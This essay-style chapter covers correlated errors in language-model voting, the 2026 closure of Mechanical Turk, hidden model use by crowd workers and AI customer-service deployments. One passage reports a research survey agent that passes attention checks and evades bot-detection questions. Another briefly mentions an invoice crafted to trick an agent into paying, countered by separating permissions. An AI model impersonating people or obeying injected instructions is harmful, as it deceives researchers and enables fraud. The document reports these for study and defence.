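Suppose three workers each get 10% of items wrong, and one worker's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If three copies of a model are wrong on the same 10% of items, their majority vote is also wrong on those items.

Most real cases fall somewhere between. As a simple model, suppose that three voters give identical answers on a share r of the items, chosen at random, and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then r, and the majority is wrong on

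r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2.8%

of the items. With a correlation of 0.6, that is 7.1%. Extra voters remove mistakes only where the voters are independent, so even a thousand of them would leave an error rate of 6%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor from a different model of correlated errors.

In the invoice example, the model's 4% error rate made it cost $20.50 per invoice, compared with $15 for the clerk. Taking the majority vote of three answers would cut the model's cost to $3.84 if their errors were independent, but only to $14.43 if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. In the correlated case, the good $1 check would save far more, bringing the total to $5.66 per invoice.

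### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

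Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all be counted as making the same error. People might also find the same wrong option tempting, so random choice is a weak baseline.

Forecasts avoid the first problem because they can be checked against what happens. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from earlier research on different questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, while answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so changing the model helped much more than asking the same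 one again.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for turning a correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r),

where N is the number of voters and r is the correlation between them. Three voters with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. As N grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ r, which sets a limit on what any number of voters can be worth:

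| Who answers | Task | Correlation of errors | Limit on effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| People | Forecasts | 0.1–0.3 | 3.3–10 |

Studies of model raters give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting them could yield a third vote. In *RoPoLL* (2026), which used 13 models, the gains levelled off at about three.

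A vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out that many reported gains from voting were measured by comparing one model's repeated answers with a single answer from the same model. A company choosing a system needs to compare the vote with the best model it could buy.

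Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model solves a mathematics problem correctly in 40% of its attempts and its mistakes are spread over dozens of numbers, the correct answer still gets the most votes. But if an invoice could belong to only two accounts, every mistake is a vote for the same wrong account, so a model that is right 40% of the time will usually produce a majority for the wrong one.

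Some pairs of models are also close to independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far ten models' answers deviated on 62 questions. Claude's and Gemini's deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.74 for their errors in the forecasting study. The two studies measured different things, so a company can't assume that either figure applies to invoices. It has to measure the correlation on its own items, using the reference answers it already needs for measuring error rates.

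### Checking with a second model

Soylent barred workers from verifying their own work. This rule is hard to reproduce with language models, because a fresh request still goes to a model with the same blind spots. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked down their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

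Using a checker from another company reduces the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that models from all four families it tested favoured answers from their own family. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the best models from different companies still share many mistakes. Disagreement between two models is therefore more informative than agreement. If they assign an invoice to different accounts, at least one is wrong and a person should check the invoice. If they choose the same account, both may still have misread it.

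A checker is more useful when it has evidence that the first model lacked. *JuryProbe* (2026) studied panels of models that judge factual claims without consulting any source. All the models on a panel can miss the same false claim, so the method identifies the approvals most at risk of being wrong and sends those to be checked against sources. For an invoice, the source would be the contract or the delivery record. The code that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added works for the same reason, since a program that searches a text for a phrase doesn't share the model's tendency to report phrases that aren't there.

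### One agent or several

Current agents can edit a whole report, look things up and revise their own work, so it is less clear whether to divide the job among several of them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out the arguments for and against this. Tran and Kiela argue that, for the same amount of reasoning, a single agent makes better use of information, because a summary passed between agents can lose information but can't add any. But Tang and colleagues prove that the relative advantage of several agents grows with the number of steps, and another team completed a million-step task without an error by assigning each step separately.

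Both views can be right, because an agent may make more mistakes as a task goes on, and each handover also makes the result somewhat worse. In the paper's model, splitting the work helps only when the task exceeds a certain length, and only if the increase in mistakes eventually outweighs the harm from a handover. A company can estimate both effects from its own trial runs.

On the tasks researchers have tested, a single agent usually does better than a group. In comparisons collected by *PACE* (2026), groups of agents beat one attempt by a single agent in 37% of 358 cases. When the single agent could make several attempts, groups won only 24% of 360. One study supplied half of the 358 comparisons, so their average deserves some caution. Groups helped with financial research that agents could do in parallel, and did worse on software and planning, where each step depends on the last. They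 also helped when a tight limit cut off the single agent's reasoning, but that advantage disappeared once the limit was raised.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent on business software with the most common division of work, in which one agent plans and another carries out the plan. With a capable model, the single agent succeeded on 78.7% of tasks and the pair on 78.8%, but the single agent was cheaper. The pair did modestly better with weaker models. This fits *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), in which teams of small models outperformed much larger single ones. Dividing the work may therefore suit a company that wants to use cheap models or keep its data on its own computers.

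AI companies run large groups of agents. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 can divide a task among up to 300 agents. In Anthropic's research system, one agent directs others that search in parallel, but Anthropic attributes most of the gain to the extra computation. When a researcher named Carlini ran sixteen agents on a shared list of tasks, progress stalled once they all hit the same bug. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls the information lost in messages between agents a "coordination tax". Soylent's workers had a similar problem when they shortened the same sentence without seeing each other's cuts.

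A capable agent has little need for the parts of Find-Fix-Verify that split a job into pieces small enough for a stranger, or that stopped a lazy worker from choosing the easiest error to fix. Independent verification is still worthwhile, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but can't be relied on to detect the ones it does make.

Other reasons to divide work have nothing to do with ability. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that separate agents are easiest to justify when they have different permissions, owners or expertise that someone can check. An agent that reads invoices from strangers might receive one written to trick it into sending money. If that agent can't make payments, and the paying agent sees only invoices the manager has approved, the trick has to get past the manager too.

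## The closure of Mechanical Turk and the market for human data

Soylent and the other crowd workflows needed strangers willing to do small tasks, and for years they found them mainly on Mechanical Turk. When Amazon closed the marketplace in 2026, language models could do many of its tasks for much less money, but that does not fully explain the closure. The quality of the work had collapsed before ChatGPT existed, and by 2026 other companies were earning large sums from human work on AI.

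### How Amazon closed it

At the end of June 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers from 30 July. A notice on its site read, "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." On 25 August, CNBC reported that the whole service would close on 30 September, and it did. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which approval was automatic.

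Amazon gave almost no reason for closing Mechanical Turk. A banner on the site mentioned an "assessment" of the kind Amazon regularly makes of its services, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) found no separate statement. The article also notes that the figure of more than 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's old documentation, and Amazon didn't say how many were still active.

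Mechanical Turk was one of several Amazon tools that stopped taking new customers on 30 July, according to a list by Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company. Two of the others, Ground Truth and Augmented AI, also let customers send work to people. But the list includes Debugger and Model Monitor, which help engineers find faults in their own models and do not involve crowd work. This gives Amazon's explanation some support, since the automation of microtasks would be no reason to close those two tools to new customers.

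### Pay and dependence

Krystal Kauffman, the former worker whose account of the closure appeared in September 2026, started on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. She says she had no meaningful choice. When workers complained about pay, Amazon's defenders often replied that they had chosen to accept the rates, or that the site was never meant to provide a full-time job. The work attracted carers, single parents and people with disabilities because few other employers offered the same flexibility. In 2016 the International Labour Organization found that 37% of the site's workers relied on it as their main income.

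The median wage of about two dollars an hour comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018). Kotaro Hara and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks, and found that only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted much more of the work.

Unpaid time accounts for some of the difference. The Atlantic (2018) described a worker called Erica who had completed more than 6,000 surveys and had a high rating. The best tasks disappeared within moments, so she had to watch the site constantly without pay. A worker could therefore earn a poor hourly wage even when requesters paid fairly for the minutes each task took.

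Workers could also lose their accounts without warning. Some workers whom Amazon locked out couldn't withdraw money they had earned or get records they needed for their taxes, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*. Computer Weekly reported that staff told some to open a new account, although one worker said a second account was a "huge violation" of Amazon's terms. Kauffman, who became an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon in 2020, says Amazon could ban people for sharing an internet address with a relative in the same house.

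Only some workers saw the banner, and most of those Kauffman met heard about the closure from one another. Amazon's email arrived on 27 August, a little over a month before the site closed. *Losing a piece of my life* (Schlosser, 2026) reported both nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that some insurance and travel companies still depended on the site and were rushing to replace it.

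### Why it declined

Many reports connected the closure with AI. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no specific reason, but that the shutdown came as AI was taking over some of the simple tasks the site had relied on people to do. AI is a plausible cause, given how cheaply models now label text, but it doesn't explain the timing of the decline, because some of the most damaging evidence about the site predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

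For *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (2023), Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues posted nearly the same survey about social media four times over nine years. Each time they admitted only workers based in the United States with an approval rate of at least 95%. They discarded responses with too many faults, such as nonsense answers, blanks, or wrong answers to questions that tested whether the person had read the text.

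| Date of survey | Responses | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 250 | 2.4% |
| April 2018 | 500 | 5.2% |
| February 2019 | 500 | 12.4% |
| June 2022 | 250 | 88.8% |

Marshall and colleagues attribute the bad responses more to poor English than to bad faith. Many of the workers in 2022 seemed to be trying to answer but couldn't write fluently, and some apparently typed the question into a search engine and pasted in the results. The usual safeguards no longer reliably caught them. The team discarded responses from 222 people, 69 of whom had answered both reading questions correctly. A researcher who relied only on those questions would have kept 95 responses, nearly three quarters of them bad.

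It is less certain how so many people with weak English passed as Americans with excellent records. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, found a global trade in filling out surveys for money, including Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker identities. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes his conclusion that what looks like a bot is often "just a person who's in a different country". If an account's approval rating could be bought with the account, the rating Amazon had designed the marketplace around no longer described the person doing the work.

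Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) reports a 2024 study that gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so answers to the two should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated on two rival sites, Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect, but over 96% were positively correlated on Mechanical Turk, probably because many people chose similar answers all the way down the page. Neither restricting the survey to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% nor using standard checks for careless answers solved the problem.

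Somewhat under half of the Mechanical Turk participants gave contradictory answers, compared with about 1% on Connect and none on Prolific. That was enough to make the correlation positive for the whole group instead of negative, so a psychologist who used the data could have reported the opposite of the truth.

Both studies concern surveys, where the requester has no answer key. A company buying labels could include items with known answers and drop the workers who failed them, so it may have suffered less, though it would have had to pay for more checking.

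Amazon seems to have done little to reverse the decline. Pawloski said that Amazon had put fewer resources into the site for years, while rivals appeared and many workers moved to them. In 2018 Amazon began promoting the marketplace as a source of labels for training AI, but this didn't restore its position. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) quotes a worker who compared the news to seeing an old friend "well past their expiration date" finally put to rest.

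All of these causes probably contributed. Fraud and weak screening had badly damaged the site's surveys by 2022, and competitors offered both researchers and workers better alternatives. Amazon could have tried to repair the site, but language models had by then taken over much of the simple labelling that would have paid for the repairs. AI is therefore a better explanation for Amazon's decision to close Mechanical Turk than for the site's decline. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied this explanation, which is inferred from the timing.

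### Workers who used models

Language models also damaged the marketplace because workers used them to do tasks, so requesters paid human rates for machine-written answers. Workers paid by the task earn more by finishing sooner, and from late 2022 the fastest way to finish many writing tasks was to paste the instructions into ChatGPT.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often this happened. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. Researchers had set the same task on the site years earlier, so the team had summaries that people must have written. They trained a small model to distinguish these from ChatGPT's summaries, which it did with 99% accuracy, and then ran it on the new summaries. They also recorded the workers' keystrokes.

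Of 46 new summaries, the detector classed 21, or 46%, as more likely than not to come from a language model. It was at least 98% sure that 15 of the 46, or 33%, did. The keystrokes supported the result. Five workers had typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five summaries as human. Among the pasted summaries that shared little wording with the original abstract, most looked like a model's work.

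The 46% became the best-known statistic about the site, and news reports of the closure repeated it as the share of Mechanical Turk workers who used AI. The study supports a much narrower claim, because it covered 44 workers and one task, chosen partly because it is easy for language models. The margin of error puts the 46% estimate anywhere from 31% to 61%. Workers who only had to click one of two labels would have had less reason to open ChatGPT.

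A larger follow-up on Prolific gave similar results. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that about a third of 161 workers appeared to have used a model when nobody had told them not to. The researchers then divided another 720 workers into nine groups to see what would discourage it. Workers got either no request, a hint to use their own words, or a direct instruction not to use a model. Within each of these three conditions, some workers could copy the abstract normally, some saw it only as an image, and some couldn't copy and paste at all.

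The hint made little difference. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. Asking workers afterwards did not reliably identify the rest, because only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of model use admitted it. The obstacles are also less effective now, since current models can read an image of a page as easily as its text.

The summaries that models produced kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those the detector classed as human. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. Telling workers not to use a model slightly reduced the number of keywords in their summaries. A requester who only wanted good summaries would have done better to let workers use models, and better still to pay for a model directly.

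### AI respondents in surveys

A worker who uses ChatGPT still has to read the page and click the buttons, but an agent can do that too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completes surveys by itself and gives coherent answers throughout. It passed 99.8% of attention checks. It also avoided detection by "reverse shibboleths", questions that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, so that a correct answer would reveal the machine.

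Westwood showed that such fraud is possible, but not that it is common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses did. The choice of supplier therefore seems to matter a great deal, as it did in Kay's comparison.

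Prolific, which sells access to human respondents, funded that study and built the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger by treating separate risks as one. One of them is a Prolific employee, and Rothschild once advised the company. These connections are a reason for caution, but two of them worked on the follow-up study that found a third of Prolific's own workers using models. The low figure for surveys and the high one for summaries can both be right, because most survey questions take one click while a 100-word summary takes several minutes.

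Even indirect signs of chatbot use are hard to interpret. In a pilot study on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some were probably consulting a chatbot, but people also copy text for innocent reasons. Many of the Mechanical Turk workers who pasted had only rearranged pieces of the abstract.

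### Answers and evidence about people

Requesters on Mechanical Turk had always used the same form to buy finished work and to collect information about people. A company with 200 receipts wanted the correct totals, no matter who typed them, while a psychologist who asked 200 people whether they talk a lot wanted to learn about those people. Until 2022 the difference hardly mattered, because only a person could supply either one.

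A language model can replace the worker who types out receipts, provided it is accurate enough, but it can't replace a survey respondent in the same way, because it has no talking habits to report and can only predict what people would say. Such predictions may be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but someone has to compare them with real answers to check them. The follow-up study also warns that a model which captures the average view may miss unusual ones, and cites research in which models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, wealthy people. If models secretly answered a survey about climate change, the results would probably overstate the public's concern.

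The researchers suggest that anyone planning to use crowd workers ask whether the point is to learn about human behaviour or opinions, and if so, whether the variety of the answers matters. Workers' hidden use of language models does the most harm when both answers are yes. Someone looking for work to automate can use the same questions to rule out tasks. Paid surveys may come in large volumes like other microtasks, but a start-up that had a model fill them in would be producing fake responses.

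Human labels used to test a model belong with the surveys, although they look like ordinary labelling. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model agrees with people about which messages are complaints, and the true figure is 80%. If a third of the workers secretly paste in that same model's answers, the company will measure

⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 100% = 87%.

The model appears better than it is because it helped produce the labels used to test it. The methods described earlier for replacing a human labeller, or for correcting a model's count with a human sample, fail in the same way. A company that has automated nearly all of its labelling still needs a few hundred labels that it is sure came from people, and it may have to pay much more for each than it once paid on Mechanical Turk.

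### From microtasks to experts

AI companies still buy human work, but increasingly from specialised suppliers. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) names Scale AI and Surge AI, which use vetted experts for difficult cases and quality judgements. A third supplier, Mercor, recruits professionals such as doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks for models and grade the answers.

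Appen, an Australian company of the older kind, supplied labels from a large crowd of part-time workers. Its annual reports show that revenue fell from about $447 million in 2021 to about $235 million in 2024. The newer suppliers grew quickly over the same period. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge's 2024 revenue was more than $1 billion and Scale's was $870 million. Meta then paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale.

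Appen's decline is weaker evidence of automation than it looks. Google, which accounted for about $83 million of Appen's revenue in 2023, ended its contract early in 2024. Appen's total revenue fell by only about $38 million that year, so its sales to other customers must have grown. Scale and Surge also sell more than expert work. Scale began with simple labelling, such as outlining cars and pedestrians for self-driving systems. Customers moved their spending between suppliers partly because the work changed and partly because some suppliers served the AI companies better.

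The change in pay is easier to see. In October 2025 Mercor said that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average and that it paid them over $1.5 million a day, enough for about 17,600 hours of work at that rate. A dollar now buys about 42 seconds of a Mercor contractor's time, whereas it once bought half an hour from the median Mechanical Turk worker. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Mercor's figure is a self-reported average, which a few highly paid specialists can raise. Hara's team measured a median and examined the effect of unpaid time such as searching for tasks.

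These companies' revenue can grow even as the amount of human labelling falls sharply. If a supplier's income doubles while it pays forty times as much per hour, it is buying far fewer hours than before. The growth also does little to help a former Mechanical Turk worker without a professional qualification. According to Business Insider, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 general annotators in September 2025 and announced that it would hire ten times as many specialists.

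Human data work now pays more because models can already do the simpler tasks. Once a model labels complaints as well as a crowd worker, another label from that worker barely improves it. The useful examples are the ones the model gets wrong, and finding a mistake in a tax return or a diagnosis takes someone who knows the subject.

For a founder, the prices that AI companies pay for human data are a rough guide to what models can't yet do reliably. If a laboratory pays a radiologist by the hour to grade a model's reports, it evidently doesn't trust another model to grade them. But the laboratory is also paying to fix that weakness, so the guide goes out of date quickly. The guide also covers only the work that AI companies have decided to improve. The insurance and travel companies still sending tasks to Mechanical Turk in August 2026 weren't training models, and for them the closure raised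 the question of whether a model could do the work by the end of September.

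## Customer service

Most companies never used Mechanical Turk, but nearly all of them pay people to answer customers. This work fits every version of the search rule. Large companies get thousands of similar requests a day. Their staff follow written scripts and policies, and often work by chat from another country, so the work passes Branwen's outsourcing test. Many companies already outsource it. Some customer service work is not done at all, such as the telephone support that Zuckerberg said Meta had never offered because of the cost.

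### An assistant for support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, and staff spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The company bought an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

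The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two trainers ran the compulsory three-hour sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. Members of the same team got it at different times, so the researchers, who had data on 5,172 workers, could compare the change in each worker's results with the change among colleagues who didn't have it yet. Workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour and those who never got it solved 1.7, but comparing only these figures would have exaggerated the benefit, because the first group was already solving 2.0 before getting the assistant.

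Before getting the assistant, a worker handled about 2.4 chats an hour and solved the customer's problem in 82% of them, or 1.97 problems an hour. The assistant raised this by 0.30, or 15%. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, since chats became 8.5% shorter and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction didn't change.

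The least skilled workers gained about 30%. People with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as people with more than six months did without it. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. The assistant probably passed on habits the best workers already had. Some of the gain came from learning, because workers who had used the assistant still did better than before when a fault took it offline.

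The best workers also followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these workers write fewer answers of their own, later versions will have less to learn from.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

The Swedish payments company Klarna tried to replace support staff instead of helping them. In early 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time support agents. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of Klarna's chats.

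Klarna's figure of 700 agents estimates how many people would be needed to handle the same number of conversations, not how many jobs were cut. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 2.3 million conversations shared among 700 agents come to about 20 an hour each, or three minutes per conversation. Either the assistant was answering mostly short, simple questions, or Klarna's agents had been handling several chats at once.

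In mid-2025 Klarna returned some of the work to people. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide "VIP" service while AI answered the easy questions. The company began recruiting its own customers as agents who could log in when demand rose. The analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle more complicated questions.

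Klarna kept using the assistant, though. CXM (2025) reported that by the third quarter of 2025, Klarna estimated the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. Sacra gives a similar figure for early 2026. Meanwhile, Klarna's workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000. Computer Weekly attributes this to people leaving and AI taking on their work. Customers have not left in large numbers either. Klarna (2026) reported that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 27% higher than a year earlier.

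Klarna also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. That comparison favours the assistant if it gets the easier questions, because a customer disputing a payment is likely to be less satisfied than one asking about a due date, whoever answers.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried something smaller and backed down within weeks. In July 2025 it told its union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* attributes 45 of those cuts to a new voice bot on the bank's enquiries line, which the bank said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports instead that calls were rising, managers were scrambling to offer overtime, and team leaders were answering the phones.

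The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased, apologised, and told Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the 45 jobs unnecessary. It let the staff choose whether to stay, move to another position or leave.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week, the Australian standard, work 1,710 hours, so those calls would account for all their time only if each took about 51 minutes. At a generous 15 minutes of paid time per call, the bot would have freed about 13 people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank later called its assessment of staffing needs incomplete.

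Calls can also rise while a bot is working well, because demand changes for other reasons. The bank could have sent a random share of callers straight to a person for a month and compared how much staff time the two groups needed.

### Easy requests go first

Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that a spokesman for the bank had said it was "automating simple queries". Most companies start with simple queries, and, as with the clerk's invoices, the items left for people take longer than average. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a day, of which 700 take four minutes and 300 take twenty. A bot that handles all the four-minute requests handles 70% of the requests but only 32% of the work. If the company then cuts its staff by 70%, it keeps less than half the people it needs.

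The staff's measured performance also gets worse. Their average time per request has risen from 8.8 minutes to 20, and the customers who reach them have more serious problems and have already spent time with a bot. A manager comparing the two sets of figures could conclude that the staff are slow and the bot should handle more requests.

New recruits lose the requests they used to learn on. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan argues that unless employers replace this training with paid apprenticeships, they will demand experienced workers while no longer training any. An assistant like the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied can make up for some of the lost practice. That assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers seldom saw but which came up in enough past chats for it to learn from. It offered no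 suggestions for the rarest problems.

### Closed conversations and solved problems

Customers may stop writing because their problem is solved or because they have given up. To tell which happened, a company can check whether the customer comes back. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, did this at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose shopping site Taobao received about 400,000 chat requests a day about returns, refunds and similar problems.

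A chatbot deals with each customer first. It looks up their past orders and suggests a solution from a fixed list. If that doesn't help, the customer can switch to a human worker in the same window. For the experiment, Alibaba gave some of these workers, chosen at random, an assistant based on a language model. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution, which the worker could change or ignore.

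Workers who used the assistant identified problems sooner and finished chats faster, and their customers gave them higher ratings. But the assistant had no significant effect on how many customers returned within three days with the same problem. If Alibaba had looked only at ratings, it would have thought the assistant helped workers solve more problems.

The weakest workers gained the most, as at the software company, but the top fifth did worse with the assistant, with lower ratings and more returning customers. These workers used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it, so trusting it too much probably wasn't why they did worse. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers switched between simultaneous chats, because the workers stayed away from each chat longer and replied more slowly.

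Of these deployments, Alibaba's has the best evidence that it worked, because access to the assistant was randomized. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba, but the team reported the harm to the company's best workers as well as the gains. The experiment tested only the assistant, not the chatbot that handles customers on its own. Alibaba had also limited what either could get wrong, since the chatbot chose from a fixed list and a person decided whether to use the language model's drafts.

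### When an answer binds the company

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

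Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) says this suggests the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and calls it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a chatbot is part of a company's website, that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

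Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. The case also does not show how often language models make such mistakes. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada never explained to the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

The ruling matters more for the cost of an error, because a chatbot may mislead everyone who asks, while an employee who misunderstood the policy would have misled only some callers. If 500 customers had relied on the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have been about C$325,000.

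### Succeeding every time

A company can test for such mistakes before customers encounter them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this purpose, developed at Sierra, which sells customer service agents. One language model plays the customer. The agent being tested has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records, either at an online shop or at an airline.

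In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent should return the bottle for $54.04 and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64. A program checks that the shop's records show this return and no other change, and that both amounts appear in the agent's messages. It doesn't check whether the agent asked Davis to confirm the return first, as the policy requires, so an agent that skips this step can still pass.

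Many customers will bring a shop the same problem in slightly different words, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. If the agent succeeded on c out of n tries, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k from all n. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

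Suppose an agent handles Davis's request correctly on six tries out of eight. The eight tries form 28 different pairs, and in 15 of them both tries succeeded, so pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. The older measure pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds:

| Number of tries (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
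| 4 | 21% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

The older measure suits a programmer, who can test several versions of some code and keep one that works, but a customer gets only one answer.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 test, succeeded 61% of the time on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight tries, was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have done some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, which is a kind of failure a company can plan for.

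The team also removed the written policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 percentage points on the shop's tasks, which suggests that the model had been relying mostly on common sense. The score fell by 22.4 points on the airline's tasks, because common sense can't supply rules such as a baggage allowance that depends on membership level and cabin. Air Canada's deadline for bereavement fares was another such rule.

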